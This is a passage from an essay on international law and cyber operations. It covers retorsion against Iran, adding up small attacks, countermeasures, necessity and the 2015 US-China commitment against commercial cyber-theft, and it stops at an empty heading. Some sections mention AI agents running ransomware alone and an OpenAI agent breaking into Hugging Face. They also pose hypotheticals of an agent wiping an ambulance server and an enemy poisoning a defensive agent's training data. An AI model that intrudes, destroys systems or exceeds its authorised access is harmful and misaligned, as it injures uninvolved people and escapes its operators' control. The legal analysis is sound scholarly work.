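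Cutting ties raised none of these problems. Diplomatic relations depend on the consent of both sides, so a state can end them for any reason, and Stroppa lists Albania's decision as an example of retorsion. Retorsion, unlike countermeasures and self-defence, does not have to be proportionate, but Rama still defended the decision as "fully proportionate to the gravity and risk of the cyberattack", according to DW's *Albania cuts ties with Iran amid cyberattack allegations* (2022).

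Breaking off relations with Iran did not end the attacks. Just Security's *Will Victims of Cyber Attacks Soon Get Their Day in Court?* reports that hackers struck again within days, and that over the whole episode they paralysed Albania's border entry system and exposed the identities of police informants. Рудич (2026), in *Публичная перепалка* ("A public spat"), reports that in June 2026 Rama again accused Tehran of a large campaign of "cyberterrorism" against state institutions. By then Albania had already broken off relations, its strongest diplomatic gesture, and could not do so again.

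*Albania Records More Than 14.6 Million Cyberattack Attempts* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that Albania's cyber security authority counted 14,628,595 attempted attacks in the first half of 2026, about 56 a minute. It does not state where they came from or whether any succeeded. Such a total is useless to a lawyer, who cannot add incidents together in law without knowing who was behind them and what they did.

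### Adding up attacks to justify force

In the 1970s Israel bombed Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) strongholds in Lebanon and said it was answering a long series of small attacks. It argued that together they amounted to an armed attack, even if each one alone might not have. Lawyers called this the "needle prick" theory, and now usually call it accumulation of events. Michael McLaughlin, a former adviser to US Cyber Command, writes in *Deterring the Next Invasion* that the UN Security Council refused to add the attacks together and judged the bombing unlawful. He wants governments to revive the theory and apply it to hacking.

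The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has discussed the idea in three cases:

- In *Nicaragua* (1986), it asked whether cross-border raids amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively", and found that it knew too little about them to decide.
- In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The judges asked whether these incidents were an armed attack, either alone or combined with others that the United States blamed on Iran. They concluded that the incidents were not, even "taken cumulatively".
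- In *Armed Activities* (2005), Uganda had sent troops into Congo after repeated rebel raids. The judges held that even if the raids could be added together, they were not Congo's acts.

McLaughlin's view that a general rule is emerging from these judgments seems too strong. The judges have never rejected adding incidents together, but they have never relied on it to find an armed attack. A court that thinks the incidents would fall short even if combined does not have to decide whether they count as one attack.

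National positions are better evidence. Austria, Belgium, France and Singapore accept that smaller cyber operations can together amount to an armed attack. Belgium asks for "links in time, source, and cause" between the incidents, and Singapore would also combine attacks by different hackers acting in concert. The Tallinn experts would combine related incidents from the same originator if together they reach the scale of an armed attack.

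McLaughlin would go further and count incidents that are not uses of force, as long as their combined consequences are grave enough. This version is the most open to abuse. Almost every government could list many hostile acts by its main rival, and if theft, propaganda and brief outages all count, it may see that list as an armed attack.

### Adding up attacks to show a breach

Under Article 15 of the ILC Articles, a state can break an obligation through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs when the latest act and the earlier ones are together enough to constitute a violation, and it then counts as having lasted since the first act. Article 15 does not give the victim a right to use force.

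In August 2026 the legal scholar Asaf Lubin and a co-author proposed using Article 15 against ransomware, software that locks victims' data until they pay (Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality*). Most ransomware victims are small, so an attack considered separately will rarely be serious enough to breach international law. Gangs claimed 6,883 attacks on their leak sites in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before, and governments increasingly use such gangs for political ends. In July 2026 researchers described what they believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out alone. When a login failed, the agent corrected its approach in 31 seconds.

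Lubin and his co-author argue that accumulation of events is the form Article 15 takes in the law of self-defence. If so, lawyers should also be able to add incidents together under the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force. These rules overlap, because an armed attack is also a use of force and, on the view they adopt, every use of force is also an intervention and a breach of sovereignty. It would be odd to allow incidents to be added together only for armed attack, the most serious of these wrongs.

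The main obstacle is the International Law Commission's own commentary, which limits Article 15 to obligations that concern a pattern of conduct by definition, such as the bans on genocide and apartheid. The European Court of Human Rights drew a similar distinction in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), a case about the ill-treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland. It held that a practice of unlawful acts is not a separate violation from the acts themselves. On this narrow reading, intrusions that are each lawful do not become unlawful because there are many of them.

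The two scholars reply that the text of Article 15 contains no such limit and that the commentary's examples are only illustrations. Tribunals have also gone beyond those examples, for instance by finding "creeping expropriation", where a government takes an investor's property through a series of small measures. Ecuador told the ICJ that Colombia had violated its sovereignty through thousands of flights that sprayed weedkiller near the border, but the two countries settled before judgment. For cyber operations, the clearest support comes from Canada, whose national position accepts that a series of activities can breach sovereignty even if no single one would.

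The proposal is convincing for sovereignty, though it may not need Article 15. As with the Exchange servers, a government that requires substantial harm already has to add up the harm across its territory. Article 15 is more useful for deciding when the breach began, which affects how much compensation the victim can claim.

Christian Tams, a German international lawyer, warned that accumulation could become an "open-ended license to use force". Lubin and his co-author answer that a breach of sovereignty or an intervention gives no right of self-defence, so adding up small attacks to prove either cannot make it easier to justify force. This answer holds until the total amounts to a use of force, which the United States already considers enough for self-defence. An American government that accepted their reasoning could then treat enough small intrusions as a reason to fire missiles. For states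 that distinguish force from armed attack, the danger is instead that governments will combine unrelated incidents to justify countermeasures, a risk that Lubin and his co-author acknowledge.

### Five thousand small intrusions

In a hypothetical campaign, AI agents break into 5,000 small firms, town halls and clinics in state B over 50 days and lock their files. Each victim needs two days of a technician's time to recover, which costs $1,280 at $80 an hour. In total, recovery takes 10,000 working days, or about 45 years of one person's work, and costs $6.4 million.

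B's investigators trace 3,000 intrusions to the intelligence service of state A and 1,200 to a criminal gang that rented the same software. They cannot trace the other 800. Unless the gang was working with A, B can count only the 3,000, which cost $3.84 million.

| What B must show | Self-defence (accumulation of events) | Breach of sovereignty (Article 15) | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
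| Same author | A is behind every incident counted | The same, though a milder reply needs less proof | Shared servers can link thousands of break-ins, but unrelated attackers may use the same model |
| Connection | Links in time, source and cause | A real series, not just similar incidents | One order to launch can cover the whole campaign, if B can find it |
| Cumulative effect | As grave as a conventional armed attack | Substantial harm on B's territory | The total grows faster, but the kind of harm stays the same |
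| Result | No | Arguably yes, for 3,000 intrusions | |

Accumulation of events fails here on the third row, because adding up lost working time only gives more lost working time. Even ten times as many intrusions would not make the total resemble a bombing. The result could change if locked files at the clinics had led to patients' deaths, because B would then be adding up the kind of harm that counts towards an armed attack.

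For the sovereignty claim, suppose B treats $1 million as substantial harm. If A carries out 60 intrusions a day, the total harm passes that amount with the 782nd intrusion, on day 14. That puts A in breach from day 1, and B can claim for the earlier victims too. If A launches all 3,000 intrusions within an hour, the 782nd comes after about 16 minutes. B will not know this at the time, because its investigators may need weeks to work out which intrusions were A's.

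A team of hackers tends to reuse its favourite tools and habits, which helps investigators recognise its work. Agents that adapt to each target may leave different traces every time, and Lubin and his co-author expect this to make campaigns harder to identify. Investigators might also mistake several attackers for one, because two governments and a gang that all use the same open-weight model could leave similar traces. Defenders also have better tools, including AI models. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used an open-weight model to reconstruct the agent's roughly 17,600 actions, which were too many for people to go through alone.

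Investigators can prove a common plan more easily if they get the operators' records. An order to an agent to "lock the files of small organisations in B" would connect all 3,000 intrusions, even though nobody at A chose any of the victims. Without the order, B has to infer the plan from the timing of the attacks and the choice of targets. The international lawyer Marco Roscini has pointed out that an attacker who spreads out a campaign probably wants to keep the victim from noticing that the attacks are connected.

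### How far a reply may go

Even a state that has suffered an armed attack may use force only if peaceful means have failed or would be futile. It may use only as much force as it needs to end the attack, which can be more or less than the attacker used. It must act while the attack continues or within a reasonable time afterwards.

The United States failed on necessity and proportionality in *Oil Platforms*. The judges noted that it had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that it had not thought destroying them necessary. They also found that a large operation against Iranian ships and platforms was out of proportion to a mine strike that had badly damaged an American warship but had not sunk it or killed anyone.

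Accumulation can loosen these limits. A single attack that ended in July is hard to answer with force in September, but a victim that can show a continuing campaign can say that the attack is not over. It can also compare its reply with the harm from the whole series. In *Armed Activities*, the judges made that comparison and still thought that Uganda had gone too far, because its troops had taken airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside Congo. McLaughlin accepts that the reply must be proportionate, but he also wants states to inflict "adequate punishment" on those who break international law, and neither self-defence nor countermeasures allow punishment.

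Countermeasures are the more realistic option for state B. The ILC Articles allow a victim to use them to obtain reparation as well as to stop the breach, and Article 51 requires them to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". Courts also consider how important the rights at stake are. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted American restrictions on French flights that may have cost more than France's breach of an air traffic agreement, because a principle affecting other routes was at stake. In 1997 the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water in response to Hungary's withdrawal from a joint dam project.

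Suppose B pays A $50 million a year under a treaty on gas pipelines. If B withheld one month's payment, about $4.2 million, A's loss would be close to the $3.84 million in harm, and B could pay the money once A stopped and compensated the victims. Withholding the whole year's payment would be hard to defend. Wiping A's tax records would be worse, because countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible. Article 50 puts diplomats, embassies and their archives off limits whatever their value, so Albanian police could not have seized papers from the Iranian embassy as a countermeasure.

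Article 52 also requires the victim to call on the other state to meet its obligations, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The victim may skip the notice and the offer if it has to act urgently to protect its rights, but Stroppa points out that most lawyers think it must still make the initial demand. Several governments, including Britain, Canada and Norway, have discussed urgent countermeasures in their positions on cyber operations, where advance notice might let the other side move its servers.

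Margulies worries that very strict limits on a reply reward whoever attacks first. He would give a victim some latitude in judging proportionality if it has taken precautions like those he proposes for attacks in war. He admits that the law does not yet impose a full duty to take such precautions in countermeasures. For now, taking precautions mainly helps a state persuade others that it acted carefully.

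A state cannot take countermeasures while it does not know which state is responsible for an attack. Albania made its public accusation 54 days after the attack. During such a period, a state can rely only on the plea of necessity in Article 25, which does not require a wrongdoer. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in 1967. After other measures had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no state protested.

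A state can plead necessity only if a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest and breaking the rule is the only way to protect that interest. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state, and a state that contributed substantially to the danger cannot use the plea. Albania could hardly have relied on necessity to disable a foreign server in July 2022, because it could also protect its services by taking them offline. A power company that cannot disconnect its control system without causing a blackout would have a stronger case. France accepts only peaceful measures under this plea and says it must make a political decision in each case, which rules out leaving the decision to software.

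### An automatic counter-attack on the wrong state

After the ransomware campaign, B gives an AI agent permission to disable any machine that attacks its networks. One night the agent detects an attack from a server in state C and wipes the server nine seconds later. The server belongs to C's ambulance service. Hackers from A had taken it over to hide their location, and ambulances in C have no dispatch system for six hours.

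B has no good defence under any of these rules. It cannot claim self-defence, because it had not suffered an armed attack. It cannot call the wipe a countermeasure against C, because C had done nothing wrong, and a countermeasure against A would not excuse harm to C. Necessity fails because the agent could have blocked the traffic, and because a working ambulance service is an essential interest of C. Blocking would have been retorsion at most, and lawful whoever was behind the attack.

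Stroppa doubted that software could make the judgements these rules require, because it lacked a grasp of context. AI models have improved a lot since, and an agent today could probably write a decent legal analysis of an intrusion. But it would still lack the evidence, because nothing in nine seconds of network traffic could show that A's hackers controlled C's server. Requiring an official's approval would not help much if the official also had only a few seconds.

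Would it help B that the mistake was honest? For countermeasures, which a state takes at its own risk, the traditional answer is no.

The law on mistakes is less settled for self-defence. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other states, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts that honest and reasonable mistakes in split-second defence can be excused. The Tallinn experts would also judge a defender by the information it had at the time.

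Legal scholars have begun to apply this standard to automated weapons by asking whether the state acted in good faith and as a reasonable state would have. Software cannot act in good faith, so they look at the people who built, tested and deployed it. A reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and protect it from tampering. More cautious proposals add that the state's own hackers should try to fool the system, and that it should face a rival automated system before deployment and work with very high confidence. It is unclear whether governments would accept that a reasonable state must meet these extra requirements.

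The scholars' examples involve armed underwater drones, but the same kinds of failure could occur in B's network.

The system misinterprets its data, as happened with the ambulance server. Attackers have hidden behind other people's machines for decades, so a reasonable state would not let an agent treat the address an attack comes from as proof of who sent it. B would therefore fail even the lenient test.

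Suppose an enemy, A, had secretly altered the training data of B's agent so that it would mistake C's ambulance servers for hostile ones. B's responsibility would then depend on how well it had protected and tested the agent. If A tampered with the data before B's final tests, a careful B should probably have noticed. If A got past good security after those tests, B could argue that its mistake was reasonable or plead force majeure. A might share responsibility for the harm to C if A could foresee what the agent would do.

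**Two automated systems provoke each other.** B's agent probes a server in A to trace an attack. A's agent treats the probe as an attack and disables the machine that sent it, and B's agent responds by disabling a hundred machines in A. Each government may have approved every setting its own agent used, but neither chose this exchange. Ten years ago they might have called it unforeseeable, but several governments are now developing automated defences, and both should expect these systems to encounter each other. A state that never tested for this could hardly claim it had acted reasonably.

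In all three cases it makes sense for B to have to show that it was careful, since it holds the test results and C cannot see them. Even if B successfully pleads force majeure or necessity, it might still have to compensate C for material loss, because Article 27 leaves that question open. C did nothing to create the risk, and B chose the agent for its speed, so it seems fair for B to pay for the ambulance server.

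B could avoid most of this by allowing its agent to do on its own only what would be lawful even if it had blamed the wrong state, such as blocking traffic, slowing it down or leading intruders to decoy files. Stroppa reaches a similar conclusion, but one of her examples is an agent that automatically gains access to the attacker's network and leaves officials to decide whether to use that access. This is risky because, for France and the African Union, unauthorised entry is itself a breach of sovereignty, and the network might turn out to belong to an ambulance service.

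## The 2015 US-China commitment against commercial cyber-theft

A victim state can take countermeasures only if the other state broke international law, and secretly copying files from abroad usually does not break it. But in September 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to steal company secrets this way to give businesses an advantage, a practice known as economic espionage.

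### Years of theft and a threat of sanctions

The United States had complained for years that state-backed Chinese hackers were taking intellectual property and commercial data from Western firms. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, summarises the allegations that the material was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and that the Chinese government used it in its military and shared it with Chinese companies. American officials accepted spying for national security but condemned spying for commercial gain.

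In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. President Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi Jinping at their summit in June. But Snowden's leaks came out at almost the same time and weakened Obama's position, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, which had by then bought Mandiant.

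On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The attorney general said these were the first such charges against a state actor. Prosecutors alleged that one officer copied pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building reactors in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. They alleged that another took cost and production data from the solar company SolarWorld while Chinese rivals were undercutting its prices. That data would have been useful to a competitor but of little use to an army.

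In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for significant thefts of trade secrets by hacking. By August, newspapers were reporting that officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) describe what followed in *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress. On 16 September Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop". Six days later, in Seattle, Xi said that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form" or support anyone else's attempts. Chinese police had reportedly arrested a few hackers at American request. By mid-October the Treasury had not sanctioned anyone under the order.

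### The text, clause by clause

The two presidents announced the result in Washington on 25 September 2015. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) has four clauses on cybersecurity, and the Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same four, word for word.

- On investigations, each side agrees to answer the other's requests for help in good time and to cooperate against malicious activity coming from its territory. This applies only as far as its own laws allow, and it reports on progress only "as appropriate".
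- On commercial theft, "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". This includes trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only where the theft has "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".
- On norms, both sides welcome the UN experts' report of July 2015 and agree to set up a group of senior experts.
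- On talks, ministers will meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side has answered requests, with a hotline for urgent cases.

The words "knowingly support" make the clause on theft broader than the law of state responsibility. A ministry that gives a private hacking firm only money and software is not legally responsible for the firm's thefts, but it would break the 2015 promise if it knew what the firm meant to steal and for whom.

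A government does not break the promise if it does not know about a theft. Obama said Xi had told him that with 1.3 billion people he could not guarantee everyone's behaviour, and Obama said he could not guarantee every American's either, according to the Obama administration's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The commitment has no test of what a government should have known, whereas the Tallinn experts apply one for due diligence, so officials can comply with its wording by not asking what their contractors are doing.

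The commitment also doesn't cover spying for national security. Hackers had recently taken the records of millions of people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles US federal employment, and investigators suspected China. eWeek's *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes* pointed out that thefts like this remained legitimate under the deal.

| Hypothetical theft | Does the 2015 promise cover it? |
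|---|---|
| An army unit copies a solar company's costs and gives them to a state-owned competitor | Yes |
| An intelligence service copies another government's personnel files | No, because it is not trying to help a company |
| An air force copies a fighter's designs from the manufacturer to learn the aircraft's weaknesses | No, because the purpose is military |
| Officials pay hackers, knowing that they will steal drug formulas for a local manufacturer | Yes |
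| Hackers steal the same formulas without officials knowing | No, though officials should help if the other government asks |
| A spy photographs plans in a company's office for a rival firm | No, because it involves no hacking |

The Chinese list covers the last case in its section on trade and technology, where both countries affirm that states "should not" misappropriate intellectual property for their companies' benefit, whatever the method. This is broader than the cyber clause but weaker, because "should not" sets a standard rather than making a promise, as "will" does in the cyber clause.

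The text also has no means of verification. It does not define what counts as evidence, appoint anyone to settle disputes or set a penalty. The Justice Department presented the ministers' dialogue as the way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments, but the dialogue's stated purpose was to review responses to requests for help. Stolen designs are harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because copying a design leaves the original in place. Each government would therefore have to detect the other's thefts itself and then decide whether to reveal how it had done so.

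### A promise that spread to the G20

Other governments quickly sought the same promise. Britain obtained it in October 2015, during a visit by Xi. In November the leaders of the G20, whose members include China, the United States, Russia and Brazil, affirmed at Antalya in Turkey that "no country should conduct or support" commercial cyber-theft. *Cyber Sections of the Latest G20 Leaders' Communiqué* (Poplin 2015) notes that their wording leaves room for intelligence work. China made a parallel commitment to Australia in April 2017, according to CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), and another to Canada that June. A Canadian official, quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *China, Canada vow not to conduct cyber attacks on private sector*, said that Beijing would not even have discussed the idea three or four years earlier.

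The G20 version drops the word "knowingly", which makes it stricter on paper. It also replaces "will" with "should", so the leaders were describing how states ought to behave and not quite making a promise.

None of these texts looks like a treaty, but a text can bind states without looking like one. In 1994 the ICJ held that the minutes of a meeting between Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were binding, because the foreign ministers had signed them and they recorded commitments the states had accepted. The 2015 text uses "agree" and "will", which would suit a treaty. But the two governments published separate lists of outcomes instead of a signed agreement, and Obama called the result a "common understanding". He also said that the rules in this area were not well developed, and hoped that states would build something "enforceable and clear". According to The Register's *UK/China cyber security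 deal* (2015), British spokespeople did not want to call their version legally binding when a reporter asked. Burke describes the American version as a political commitment, which seems right.

A lawyer could instead argue that Xi's speech in Seattle was enough to bind China. In 1974 the ICJ held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, even though no other state had promised anything in return. But in 1986 its judges refused to treat a public statement by Mali's president about a border dispute as binding, because Mali and its neighbour could have made a formal agreement. The United States and China could also have made one when they announced their commitment three days after the speech.

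If the promise is only political, breaking it justifies retorsion but not countermeasures, unless the theft also breaks a legal rule, such as the rule of sovereignty as France interprets it.

The promise might still become customary law if states kept it and came to believe the law required them to. Its spread from two governments to the G20 was a good start, but later accusations and denials are better evidence of whether this is happening.

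### Did the hacking fall?

In June 2016 FireEye published the best public data on whether China was keeping the commitment. It reviewed the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests, and counted 262 remote entries into victims' networks, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients, its monitoring service and automatic reports from its products, so the count covers only the intrusions FireEye could see.

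FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. These monthly figures must count each intrusion in every month it was active, because four months of new break-ins at the April 2014 level would exceed the 262 that FireEye found in over three years. The monthly figure can therefore fall because hackers start fewer break-ins or because victims remove intruders sooner.

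The blog emptywheel criticised the report for not showing where the fall had happened, and noted that the numbers might rise later as companies discovered old break-ins. Late discovery is a serious problem for the last few months of the count, but it explains much less of a fall that started in mid-2014, since by June 2016 victims had had two years to notice those intrusions. FireEye also had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company soon cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because investigations had become smaller and shorter.

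A more important limit for judging the 2015 promise is that FireEye counted break-ins at public bodies as well as companies, whatever the hackers wanted, while the promise covers only theft for commercial advantage. FireEye described ten cases of break-ins at companies between late 2015 and mid-2016. In several, the hackers collected files, apparently to take them away, but FireEye did not report seeing company documents leave the network in any of the ten. Of the four cases with the clearest subject matter, two concerned navigation technology and two concerned American military projects. None of these cases is enough to prove a breach of the promise.

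The decline also began more than a year before the deal. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment, but concluded that the agreement was one event among several larger changes.

Xi was reorganising the PLA and centralising its hacking units. This probably reduced duplicated and careless operations, but the new force that took charge of the units was created only on 31 December 2015, too late to explain the start of the fall. His anti-corruption campaign, which began earlier, gave officers a reason to stop hacking for private clients or otherwise using state equipment for their own ends.

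Hackers may also have become harder to detect. Segal warned in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that a lack of evidence of hacking is not evidence that it has stopped, and reported an American official's view that attacks had become fewer but more focused. Some groups may have moved to other victims. The security company Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

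American pressure fits the timing of the decline fairly well. The count was above 70 in April 2014, prosecutors charged the five officers in May, and the decline began around the middle of the year. This sequence alone proves little, and FireEye had seen no coordinated change in how the groups behaved. Still, the indictment and the threat of sanctions may have both reduced the hacking and led Xi to negotiate, in which case the deal was more a result of the change than its cause. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, listed the sanctions threat among several causes, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. A senior American official said at the time that the government was not ready to declare China fully compliant.

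### Accusations and denials since 2018

The talks at first went mostly as planned, with rounds in December 2015 and June 2016. The US Secretary of Homeland Security pulled out of the second round after a mass shooting in Orlando, but China still sent senior officials, NDTV reported. In August 2016 China announced that the hotline was working. In October 2017 the Trump administration and China held a new round of talks and restated the commitment almost word for word. China had therefore not treated it as expired by then, which counts against Burke's suggestion that Xi may have seen the deal as a personal promise to Obama that ended when Donald Trump took office.

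In March 2018 the US Trade Representative finished an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The Trade Representative claimed that China had violated the 2015 agreement. The State Department was less definite. In July it said only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance and might seek more talks, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). That same day James Lewis, an expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Mitchell that most people thought the deal was holding, though the trade war might destroy it.

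In October 2018 the Justice Department charged Chinese intelligence officers and their alleged hackers with stealing designs for an airliner engine that a Chinese state-owned company was trying to match. This is a clear example of economic espionage, but prosecutors dated the conspiracy from 2010 to May 2015, before the promise. An indictment that December is much more useful for judging the promise because it covered activity up to 2018. It accused two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, of working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said this violated China's commitment, and Britain said it went against China's promises to Britain and the G20.

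China's foreign ministry accused the United States of inventing facts, and said that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. Whether or not this was true, the denial matters for the development of custom because China did not claim a right to steal trade secrets. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ reasoned that a state strengthens a rule when it seems to break it but defends itself by relying on an exception within the rule. A flat denial arguably does the same. But it helps to create a legal rule only if the states believe that the law requires them to refrain from such theft, and both sides spoke of commitments and promises rather than legal duties.

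Washington's legal arguments support the same conclusion. When China challenged the tariffs at the World Trade Organization, the United States argued mainly that they protected public morals, including standards against theft, and did not argue that the broken promise justified a countermeasure. A panel rejected the public morals defense in 2020. When the Justice Department announced its charges in July 2021, on the day of the Exchange statements, the deputy attorney general still complained that China was disregarding its bilateral and multilateral commitments.

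### The summits of 2026

There is little public sign that either government relied on the promise in 2025 or 2026. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a vast intrusion into American telephone networks, because officials feared that sanctions would jeopardize a trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Salt Typhoon was mostly ordinary spying, which the 2015 promise did not cover, so the promise would have been a poor basis for sanctions.

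Trump raised hacking with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and told reporters that Xi had answered by bringing up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said, and "We spy like hell on them too", according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). Neither Nextgov nor CSIS mentioned the 2015 commitment when describing the meeting.

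Trump's remarks are compatible with that text, since both countries spy for security and the promise allows it. But Obama, standing next to Xi, had said that the United States did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain, and the whole American case rested on the difference between that and spying for security. American officials find that case harder to argue when a president says that both sides spy without making the distinction.

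The September summit in Washington shifted the subject to AI. Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026), citing Nikkei, reported that the United States planned to ask how the two countries could curb cyberattacks directed by AI. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the meeting produced new arrangements on trade and investment and launched a dialogue on AI, but left competition over technology and other questions unresolved. Trump and Xi met again in China in November, this time with Vladimir Putin, and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

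The argument over stolen technology has moved to a practice that the 2015 text covers badly. The United States has accused China of "distillation attacks", in which a developer sends a rival's AI model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. CSIS reports that three major American developers have suffered them. It is awkward to call this theft of a trade secret, because the company sells those answers to any customer. A developer who opened thousands of accounts under false names would be breaking the seller's terms and perhaps the law, but whether it had stolen "confidential business information" is debatable. An accuser would also have to show that the Chinese government had knowingly supported it.

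### Whose interests the line serves

Critics object that the line between commercial and security spying suits the United States, whose intelligence agencies reach into networks all over the world and whose companies had more secrets to lose in 2015 than most. The commitment protected those secrets without restricting the agencies' security spying. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) cites the scholar Herbert Lin's observation that the distinction exempts a wide range of espionage, and adds that the United States wanted its own services to remain free to conduct it. Obama told reporters that the G20's norms had been "drafted by the United States", according to Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*.

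The objection also concerns how the two economies work. In China the state owns many of the largest companies, so helping one of them can look like an ordinary duty of government. Documents that Snowden leaked also suggested that American agencies had spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The US director of national intelligence said in 2013 that his agencies collected economic information but did not steal trade secrets for American firms, a distinction that may not reassure foreign companies.

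One reply is that a rule can benefit the state that wrote it and still be worth having. Of the 262 intrusions FireEye counted, 80 hit victims outside the United States, in countries from Denmark to Colombia, and one victim was a private Chinese conglomerate. China now has many valuable secrets of its own. The distinction between commercial and political spying also matches a difference in their effects. Governments that read one another's plans may be less likely to start a war by mistake, and they all expect to be spied on. A company that loses a design to a subsidised rival gets no such benefit, and may stop paying for research.

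This reply gives a reason to have a line somewhere, but less reason to think the line is usable. Burke points out that neither president explained where security ended and commerce began, and that many technologies have both military and civilian uses. FireEye had the same difficulty with the navigation software its suspects were collecting, which could serve an army or a company equally well. Outsiders could not tell which one it served without seeing what happened to the files afterwards.

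American policy has since further blurred the line between commercial and national security espionage. Burke notes that the first Trump administration began to treat economic security as national security. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly on security grounds, so China can argue that stealing chip designs is a security matter too.

Automation makes the test of intent even harder to apply. Suppose a ministry sends AI agents into the networks of 200 foreign battery companies because the country's navy wants quieter submarines. They copy three million files, which nobody has read. A year later, an official in another ministry searches the files and gives twelve to a carmaker.

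The carmaker has gained the advantage that the 2015 commitment was meant to prevent. But the commitment concerns the intent behind the theft, which was military, and does not prohibit handing over the files later. If a human team had stolen only those twelve files, its selection would have been good evidence of its purpose. Agents that copy everything leave the victim no such evidence, and the order that would show the purpose is on the ministry's computers.

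## Proposals for rules on automated intrusion

Whether a theft breaks the 2015 promise depends on the government's motive, and agents that copy everything leave the victim little evidence of it. Most proposals for new rules are therefore based on something else, such as the target, the amount of automation or the agent's behaviour. Each proposal raises the questions of how a victim would notice a violation and why a government with capable hackers would agree to the rule.

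### Eleven norms and a new UN body

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime, and the UN General Assembly called on every member to follow them. Under these norms, states should help a country that asks for assistance when its critical infrastructure (services the public depends on, such as power, water and hospitals) is under attack. When asked, they should also act against such attacks coming from their own territory. States should not harm one another's computer emergency teams.

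The 2015 UN norm closest to automated sabotage says a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. The US-China promise of that year uses the same phrase. If an agent that is supposed to copy a grid operator's maps crashes the control system, nobody intended the damage, and it is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to impairing the service. The norm covers only activity that already breaches international law, so it adds little to states' existing legal obligations. No UN body investigates breaches of the norm.

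Until July 2025 a temporary working group oversaw these norms. Its members agreed to hand the work to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which is open to all UN members and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new norm on AI agents.

In *From Cyberspace to AI*, a UNIDIR study, Lopez Conte (2026) looks for lessons from the cyber talks that diplomats could use in discussing military AI, including on accountability and confidence building. Practical arrangements probably transfer best. In 2024, for example, states launched a directory of officials to contact in a cyber emergency, even though they still disagreed about much of the law. The cyber norms are harder to transfer because they mostly describe harm to a victim, while the debate on military AI is largely about how much a person must decide. A rule on automated intrusion needs to address both the harm and the human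 role in decisions, and neither forum is clearly responsible for the subject.

### A pact to leave infrastructure alone

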